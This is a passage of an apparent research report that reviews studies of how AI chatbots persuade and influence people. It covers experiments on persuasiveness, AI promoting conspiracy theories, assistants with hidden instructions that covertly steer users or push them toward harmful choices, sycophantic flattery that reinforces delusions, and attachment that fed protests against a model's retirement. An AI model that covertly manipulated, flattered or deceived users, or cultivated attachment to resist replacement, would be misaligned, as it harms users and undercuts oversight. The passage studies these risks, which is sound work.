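In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or simply to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective, producing an effect of 10.6 points against 8.3 for the simple instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

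The debater experiments point to the same mechanism. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans was too small to detect. Slowing the AI also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much.

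Nobody knows exactly why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little persuasive force, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it. This would be the worst explanation for anyone relying on epistemic vigilance, because an AI could produce a long list for any conclusion.

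Telling a model to concentrate on facts evidently does not always make it more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues used the same instruction, it helped some models slightly but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

Tailoring arguments to the individual made surprisingly little difference to how persuasive they were. The 2025 experiments tried several methods, including telling the model what a participant thought and why, and training it on conversations labelled with people's age, gender and politics. On average, this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. This seems to be because people respond to much the same arguments. But the models had only a participant's opinion, a short explanation of it and nine personal details, which is much less than an assistant could learn about its user over a year.

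### Signatures and small donations

If an AI needs someone to do something only once, it matters less that changes of opinion fade. The laboratory accomplice in Bostrom's scenario, for example, would only have to stay convinced for an afternoon.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions directly. The researchers recruited 14,779 UK adults and had AI models urge them to sign real petitions on subjects such as tree protection and child poverty. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment. In the second, from March 2026, it raised the share by 19.7 points,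 or about one extra signature for every five people. The researchers had told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, so the conversations involved some manipulation by this report's definitions.

Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. The AI got them to act on an opinion they held, which is usually easier than giving them a new one. The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight approaches. A combined approach, which let the model choose among appeals such as emotion, identity and regret, raised it by 23.7.

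Signing a petition takes very little effort. In the first experiment, the researchers gave people a more demanding task, clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation. People who had talked to the AI clicked only 2.3 more times on average, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition.

The donations in the debater study were small as well. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity under a real contract between 2016 and 2023, averaging about £36 per donor. The AI's effect was impressive at about three times the professionals', but people may be much more careful with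 £36 of their own than with £1 a researcher has just given them. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

If people were good at spotting false claims, an honest AI would persuade them better than a dishonest one. The first results were discouraging, because the more persuasive set-ups in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments tended to be less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate overall. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78 per cent to 62. The researchers estimated that combining all the most persuasive choices would produce a shift of 15.9 points, with 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate.

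The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When told to make things up, one model became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce 25 facts in ten minutes simply gets more of them wrong. This is only partly reassuring for a sceptic, because lying didn't make the AI less persuasive either. In the debater study, participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05).

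Conspiracy theories are a clearer test, because most are false and many people hold them stubbornly. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen themselves by about a fifth on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the approach to theories about events that are still developing.

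Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested whether AI can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had nearly all its safeguards removed, belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and about as effectively.

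The participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more cooperative, and their trust in AI in general rose more after talking to it. This may be partly because it agreed with something they already half believed. Whatever the reason, people who have just been misled by an AI may be more willing to talk to one again.

The truth had some advantages. When the AI argued against a theory, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one. After the misleading conversation, a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the correction came at once, and the researchers knew exactly whom the AI had misled and what it had said, which somebody outside an experiment would first have to find out.

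Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while it remained about as good at arguing against them. The drop was partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was told to promote. When it did promote the theory, it still misled people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion, which checking each claim separately would not expose.

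A newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories, even when its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Among people it was assigned to mislead, belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied in most conversations, and all three substantially increased belief. The GPT-5.2 result shows that a developer can build a model that resists such instructions. This is a much weaker defence against a misaligned AI, because in that case the developer's control has already failed.

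Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. Misleading conversations changed these posts far less than they changed private beliefs, but honest ones changed the posts a lot, making people more willing to argue against the theory and less willing to spread it. Perhaps people take more care when their reputation is at stake. If so, false beliefs would spread more slowly, though friends who might have corrected them could also be less likely to hear about them.

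### What is left of individual resistance

These results fit poorly with the sceptics' first premise, that individuals resist unwelcome influence. Thousands of people changed their opinions after talking to an anonymous partner for fifteen minutes. Sceptics can fairly reply that few of them cared much about the policies, and that Costello's participants had picked theories they were unsure about. They can also say that sensible listeners should respond to reasons. Mercier claimed only that people are hard to fool, which is consistent with good arguments persuading them.

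As far as anyone can tell, people gave false claims about as much weight as true ones. This weakens the second reply, which depends on their having responded mainly to the good reasons. The finding fits the view of Sperber's group, that listeners accept what they hear until something alerts them, better than Williams's view that they reject it by default. It also shows how little a listener can do alone against a fluent speaker who makes 37 claims, when checking even one properly might take longer than the whole conversation. The remaining resistance seems to come mostly afterwards, as people forget the arguments and return to their usual sources.

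People differed in how easily the AI persuaded them. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and estimated that the most easily persuaded quarter of participants ended up 39.1 points apart depending on which side the AI had argued. Even for the least easily persuaded quarter, the gap was 17.5 points. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and those who used it often were harder. The second result counts against Maynard's suggestion that experienced users may be more exposed, at least in a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

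Hackenburg and colleagues report no evidence that telling people a message comes from an AI makes it less persuasive. A better test would be to warn people that the AI may be lying, as *Risks from AI persuasion* proposed. In any case, a 14-point shift on a policy question, most of which disappears within months, falls well short of trusting the AI above one's other sources.

The participants also heard nobody argue the other side. In *This House Debates AI*, researchers entered an older model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. It won 51.2 per cent and came sixth out of 21 on average score. Today's models would presumably do better, but the listeners in those debates at least heard replies to the AI's arguments.

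## Why has AI persuasion had so little visible effect outside experiments?

By late 2026, there was little sign that AI had changed many minds outside experiments. Researchers paid the people in those experiments to hold a conversation and attend to it, whereas a political campaign first has to get people's attention. Sceptics can fairly cite the lack of visible effect as evidence that society's defences work, but the strength of that evidence depends on what has limited AI's influence.

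### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an assistant that people already use starts quietly arguing with them. They built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when participants had got used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

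- 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everybody) whenever the subject came up naturally.
- 1,106 people got the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people got the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as part of the final survey.

Everyone earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. The hidden instruction told the assistant to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The researchers chose this policy because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because an assistant can plausibly mention it when a conversation touches on jobs or money.

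Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely participants' opinions varied. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion and 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point figure has a 95 per cent interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of hidden persuasion was growing. Even if it had built up steadily, the hidden assistant would have needed about 85 weeks to match the single conversation.

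Velez and colleagues attribute this partly to how seldom basic income came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added an economics story to everybody's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40 per cent had still never encountered it. Subjects such as immigration and abortion would have given the assistant even fewer opportunities, since they came up in 0.3 per cent and 0.04 per cent of conversations, compared with 1.8 per cent for economic problems.

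Limited reach accounts for only a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the weakness of the message accounts for a factor of about five. The researchers estimated that the people the assistant argued with moved by 0.068 standard deviations, but they would have moved by about 0.36 if lack of contact had been the only problem. The sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many conversations in which it tried to persuade them as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

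The secrecy doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media, and gave some of them an assistant with a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the shift was still 0.101. An assistant with a hidden aim can evidently persuade people when they set out to discuss the right subject, but it does much worse when the subject has to come up on its own and the assistant can say very little about it.

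People with the biased assistant agreed slightly more strongly than the control group that their assistant was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues think this would deter a company from biasing its assistant, since customers might leave. But participants trusted the biased assistant as much as the control group trusted theirs, and sent it about as many messages. An ordinary user couldn't notice a 0.13-point difference, because detecting it requires comparing hundreds of users of each version.

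Auditors might do better, because covert persuasion still has to appear in a chatbot's replies. The researchers suggest that outsiders could regularly send a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers. Some changes are obvious without an audit. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. But two sentences about basic income in an answer about rent would be much harder to spot.

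The experiment probably understates what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, which they deliberately kept mild, and didn't train the models to be more persuasive. Participants also knew when they agreed to take part that they might see persuasive material. On the other hand, real users aren't paid to chat, and opinions on most political questions are harder to shift than on this one. The result is good evidence that society would slow this particular method down, but it provides little evidence about a pushier assistant, or one whose users bring up the relevant question themselves.

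### The price of a hearing

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, in which a person must first receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. If a campaign approaches *N* people, a share *r* receive the message, and a share *a* of those change their answer as a result, the campaign gains *N* × *r* × *a* supporters. A survey experiment measures *a* under good conditions and sets *r* to one.

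To estimate the cost of the first step, Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people for a political conversation with a chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms, first offering no payment and then offering $1. They also estimated the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. For comparison, they used an unskippable video advertisement on YouTube. Their survey experiment had found that a chatbot and a video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later.

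| Method in Chen and colleagues | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends almost entirely on the third column. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey. The median answer was 14 per cent, and the lowest was 1 per cent. They used the lowest answer for the video and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. If the video keeps 14 per cent instead, it costs about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also keeps only 14 per cent, its cost rises to between $340 and $530. The researchers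 acknowledge that their comparison may favour the chatbot, so their figures don't prove that AI persuasion is cheap.

Its findings about scale are more convincing. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (less than 1 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

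In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including attempts to do good, such as helping people give up smoking.

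Tadepalli makes a similar argument but puts more weight on who takes part in experiments. People who volunteer to discuss a policy may not hold strong views on it, and they tend to trust the AI as a source and let it write long, orderly paragraphs. A doorstep canvasser has none of these advantages. Tadepalli also applies this to a common question in AI research, which is whether success on easily graded tasks carries over to vaguer ones. He sees persuasion as a rare case where we can compare test scores with real-world results, and he finds those results disappointing.

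Both accounts describe a persuader who arrives uninvited, but someone who asks an assistant for advice is already paying attention to it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a voter who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the Los Angeles mayor's office and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude what to do. Claude linked to voter guides, then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. Nothing suggests that the advice was dishonest, but a dishonest assistant would have had the same opportunity to influence her, without spending anything to reach her.

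People still rarely ask AI assistants about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. People ask assistants about work, health and money much more often, so the lack of opportunities for AI to persuade them may be largely limited to politics.

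### Texts and advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Some campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections tried to get voters' attention by having chatbots text them. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the campaign supplied approved material and instructions, and the chatbot could then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording voters' concerns and sometimes trying to change their minds. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that a human generally wrote and sent the first message, and the AI took over if the voter replied.

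Few voters replied to AI campaign texts, and fewer had long conversations. Tadepalli, citing the CBS report, says that 1.7 per cent of one campaign's targets replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed for an hour or more. Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting, gave NPR a higher reply rate of 5 to 10 per cent, and said that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied exchanged ten or more texts, which can take less than an hour. But the firm also reported only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one per hundred texts. This is lower than its reply rate, perhaps because it texted some people several times. A group called Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that its chatbot texted more than 1.1 million voters in a Wisconsin court race and that over 10,000, or about 1 per cent, responded.

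We can combine these rates with the 21-point effect of the open conversation about basic income to see what a campaign might gain by texting a million people:

| Source of the rates | Reply | Stay, as share of those who reply | Long conversations | Net gain in supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low | 1.7% | 10% | 1,700 | about 360 |
| Tadepalli, high | 1.7% | 20% | 3,400 | about 710 |
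| NPR, low | 5% | 10% | 5,000 | 1,050 |
| NPR, high | 10% | 20% | 20,000 | 4,200 |

Even these numbers probably overstate AI's usual persuasive effect. The 21-point effect was on opinions about an unfamiliar policy with no party label, and the researchers measured it straight after the conversation. People who text a campaign's chatbot for an hour may already be keen supporters or enjoy arguing with it.

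But if a million people regularly used the hidden assistant and it really did shift support by 1 percentage point, it would gain 10,000 supporters, more than twice the best figure in the table. This comparison is rough at best because the 1-point estimate is uncertain. Still, a company or an AI that already has a large audience may gain more by weakly influencing everyone in it than a campaign gains by strongly influencing the few who reply.

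Campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms as in the 2024 election cycle, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which also reports that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 per cent of the ads. Spending rose quickly towards the end, from $137 million in mid-October (Wesleyan Media Project, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026) to $187 million.

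Tadepalli argues that if these advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead they lost badly, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that the campaigns admitted the advertisements weren't very effective.

This is a poor test of AI persuasion because the advertisements used AI to make pictures, not to answer people's doubts. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans used AI to show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Campaigns have made such advertisements for decades, and Kalla and Broockman's experiments give little reason to expect much effect from them late in a general election. Republicans might have lost by slightly more without the advertisements, and a four-point polling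 error could easily hide a one-point effect.

Labels may have weakened the advertisements too. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study in which the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Voters trusted the labelled videos significantly less. That might protect them from fakes, but it could also lead them to dismiss genuine footage labelled as AI.

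### Covert influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than most election campaigns, and Tadepalli finds that AI hasn't helped them much either. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used its models, including some from Russia, China and Iran. The first report rated five operations on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above 2. Several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, apparently because no one else was replying.

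He also mentions that a watchdog, the Midas Project, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts that a slogan from an unknown account ever changed anybody's mind. He may well be right, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

A more serious problem with the OpenAI evidence is that it covers only operations OpenAI caught. An operation that won a large audience without revealing its origin would be missing from the list. The first report also dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. The evidence does show that fluent, easily produced text doesn't attract an audience by itself, which supports Simon's point about attention. But it is much weaker evidence that society can spot a skilful operation.

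### A forum where people wanted arguments

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the attention problem in a covert experiment that became public in 2025. They ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Readers can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The accounts claimed false identities when it suited the argument. One posed as a rape victim and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

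The neuroscientist David Eagleman reports that the bots succeeded 17 per cent of the time, and 18 per cent when they had a rough profile of the person's age, location and politics. Survey experiments also found that tailoring added little. Nobody on the forum noticed the bots in four months, though Eagleman considers it one of Reddit's most critically minded communities. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers.

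We shouldn't compare the 17 per cent with the percentage-point effects above. A delta can mark a small change of mind, people on this forum are unusually ready to give one, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The invented identities make the result even harder to interpret, because a reader might have been persuaded by an argument or manipulated through sympathy for a victim who didn't exist. In the terms Sperber's group used, readers may have judged the argument competently but badly misjudged the speaker.

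The experiment still counts against the view that people resist AI persuasion in ordinary life. The readers weren't paid to listen, and they could look up facts or consult others. It also weakens the claim that society would get a warning, since thousands of sceptical readers raised no alarm about accounts that were lying to them. The persuasion became visible only because the forum has a button for recording it. If the bots had changed as many minds in a parents' group or a workplace chat, there would have been no record of it.

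### From "no visible effect" to "strong defences"

Sceptics argue that society's defences must be strong because AI has changed few minds in public life. The strength of this argument depends on how likely we would be to see the same result if the defences were weak. Suppose we would see no visible effect 95 per cent of the time with strong defences and 80 per cent of the time with weak ones. Someone who began with even odds should then be only about 54 per cent confident that the defences are strong. These numbers are invented, but there are several reasons to think that weak defences could easily have produced the same result.

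Most attempts at AI persuasion were feeble. Campaigns used AI for attack advertisements, and propagandists used it for comments that nobody read. The flood of AI misinformation that many people expected in the 2024 American election never arrived. PolitiFact found plenty of misleading claims about voting machines and mail-in ballots, but they mostly relied on old techniques such as false text posts and images taken out of context. One researcher told PolitiFact that deceivers hadn't needed generative AI. If so, the absence of AI deception in 2024 is not evidence that voters were hard to mislead, because older methods were already misleading them.

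Measurement is also poor. Linch thinks researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Even careful field experiments can miss small effects. Velez and his colleagues had 2,566 people in their main comparison and still couldn't distinguish a 1-point shift in support from zero. They would have needed roughly 37,000 for the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift that small. An election has no control group, so a 1-point shift, which is enough to decide a close race, could go unnoticed.

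People have also chosen to limit what AI does. NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell voters in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, and that many campaigns prefer not to admit using AI texting. Some firms refuse to offer it because a chatbot might say something false or horrific in the candidate's name. Companies that run popular assistants could lose customers if caught steering users. These restraints work because campaigns and companies fear embarrassment, lawsuits or lost business. A misaligned AI might care about these only as reasons to avoid getting caught.

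The remaining defence is that people ignore most of what strangers send them, true or false, which makes mass persuasion slow and expensive for anyone without an audience. This differs from epistemic vigilance, since somebody who deletes a text unread hasn't judged its argument. The defence is also rather narrow, because it offers little protection against a source people consult by choice. Velez and his colleagues expect opportunities for persuasion to grow as people rely on chatbots for more of their lives, and they want future tests to record how often persuasive content reaches users, as well as how well it persuades them.

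## Can AI influence people without arguing with them?

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure what happens when an AI argues for a conclusion. But people also change what they do because they have grown fond of someone, because that person keeps agreeing with them, or because they have stopped making certain decisions alone. If an AI gained influence in these ways, people's resistance to argument would protect them much less.

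### Why vigilance may not help

Attachment weakens the part of epistemic vigilance that checks whether a speaker can be trusted. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every evening for a month no longer treats it as a stranger and judges it largely by its patience and apparent kindness. They may also do things for its sake, such as paying to keep it running, without accepting any new claim.

Flattery avoids the scrutiny people give to claims that conflict with their beliefs, because it agrees with what they already think. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him, and a chatbot tells him he is right to be suspicious. He raised the idea himself, so he has no reason to feel persuaded, but he is now more confident and more likely to act.

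When people rely on an AI, there may be no claim for them to check. A person who asks an assistant to write a difficult message and sends it unchanged hasn't weighed an argument. Such reliance is often sensible, and people depend on accountants and doctors in much the same way. But users who no longer form their own views have nothing to compare the advice with if it gets worse.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

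The best experiment on attachment comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of them had already used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily.

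All participants used the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but the researchers varied how much it behaved like a friend. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in those numbers that went with relationship-seeking replies, and added or subtracted it in different amounts. This produced five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, talked about itself and expressed emotion. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version and to a topic, either personal matters or politics.

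In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because ratings of the cold versions had risen. Attachment grew over the same period. The main measure of attachment was how sad people said they felt when the conversations ended, which they reported each week. This sadness was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all the groups, and slightly faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, so it may partly reflect the approaching loss of the chatbot.

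When the study finished, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but the relationship-seeking and cold groups did not differ significantly on average. Many people said goodbye even to the coldest version, and some of this may be ordinary politeness. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a parallel study where people had talked to the chatbot only once. Participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

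For 23 per cent of participants, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that combining a relationship-seeking chatbot with personal conversations produced one extra case for every 11 people. That ratio is worrying for such short conversations, though someone can fit the pattern without having a clinical addiction. A month of relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

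People became most attached to a moderately friendly version, and the most intense one put them off. This limits what an AI could gain simply by being warmer, but developers wouldn't have to build anything unusual to produce the strongest attachment. The researchers placed 100 existing models on the same scale, where 0.5 produced the most attachment and 1 was the maximum. The median 2025 model was at 0.28.

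### An assistant with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when people seek advice from an assistant that is secretly working against them. They gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant, and rated them again.

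One assistant tried to help. Another had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Result in Sabour and colleagues | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, conflicts | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
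| Found the assistant helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful, conflicts | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, conflicts | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8 per cent for the helpful assistant on purchases and 62.3 per cent for the hidden aim, but the gap is large either way.)

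The tactics didn't lead more people to switch to a harmful option, but they did make people more suspicious when the decision was about a purchase. An assistant that recommends the wrong thing in a friendly voice may therefore be harder to catch than one that uses a list of manipulation tactics. Even the assistant with the list rarely made things up. In the personal conflicts, 46 per cent of its replies tried to make the user feel good, and about 2 per cent contained fabricated information.

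These choices cost the participants nothing, and people spending their own money might read reviews or ask a friend. The percentages are also rough, because each group had about 40 people. Still, most participants thought an assistant working against them was helping.

### What happens in ordinary use

An Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for similar problems in real conversations. It used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, checking for cases where Claude might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on their own values.

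About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. The user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1 per cent in software development.

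Distorted beliefs usually came from flattery. Users asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built on the answer. Claude rarely made things up outright. In these cases, the AI mostly followed its users in directions they had already chosen. A misaligned AI with a particular goal would have to lead people toward it, and this study provides little evidence about how easily it could.

Conversations with at least moderate potential for harm also received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted a false belief. Ratings fell only when users had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. Training a model on these ratings would therefore penalise harm only when users noticed it, and otherwise reward it.

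Sharma and colleagues think they probably underestimate the rate of actual harm, because people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot. But the classifier could also overcount harm, since an AI reading a transcript can't check whether, for example, a user's brother really is stealing from them.

### GPT-4o and its defenders

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these ratings probably weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company finished the release on 25 April and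 began withdrawing the update three days later.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Training had rewarded answers that people liked, and people liked agreement. Nothing suggests that the model had a plan. This is probably the clearest public example of a widely used AI influencing people in a way its developer didn't intend. Society's defences worked well, since the worst was over within a week.

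OpenAI kept an earlier version of GPT-4o available, and many users grew attached to it. When the company replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested within hours, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 protest posts from only 381 accounts. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed emotional attachment, and 13 per cent mentioned dependence on the model for work.

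OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people. Some of them used OpenAI's service for software developers to try to recreate the model on their own computers. Users also campaigned online to save it, but OpenAI retired it anyway. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts under the campaign's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 29 per cent mentioned users' rights.

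*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. Users' protests did delay GPT-4o's removal by about six months, so in this case the human resistance that sceptics expect to slow an AI slowed its developer instead.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o is limited evidence of AI influence. The campaigners weren't defending the flattering April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier, and the company was replacing an old product rather than shutting down a dangerous one. Customers also fight for products that have no influence over them. In 1985, protests led Coca-Cola to bring back its old recipe within three months of changing it. A company that believed a model was dangerous might have ignored such protests, but it would have had to convince its customers of the danger. One OpenAI employee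 publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", which evidently didn't persuade the campaigners.

### Delusions and creeds

Doctors have published several cases in which a chatbot reinforced a patient's delusions. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions of grandeur, hallucinations and a mild fever after a week without sleep. Her parents found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot over the previous three months. The chatbot had told her that a boy returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

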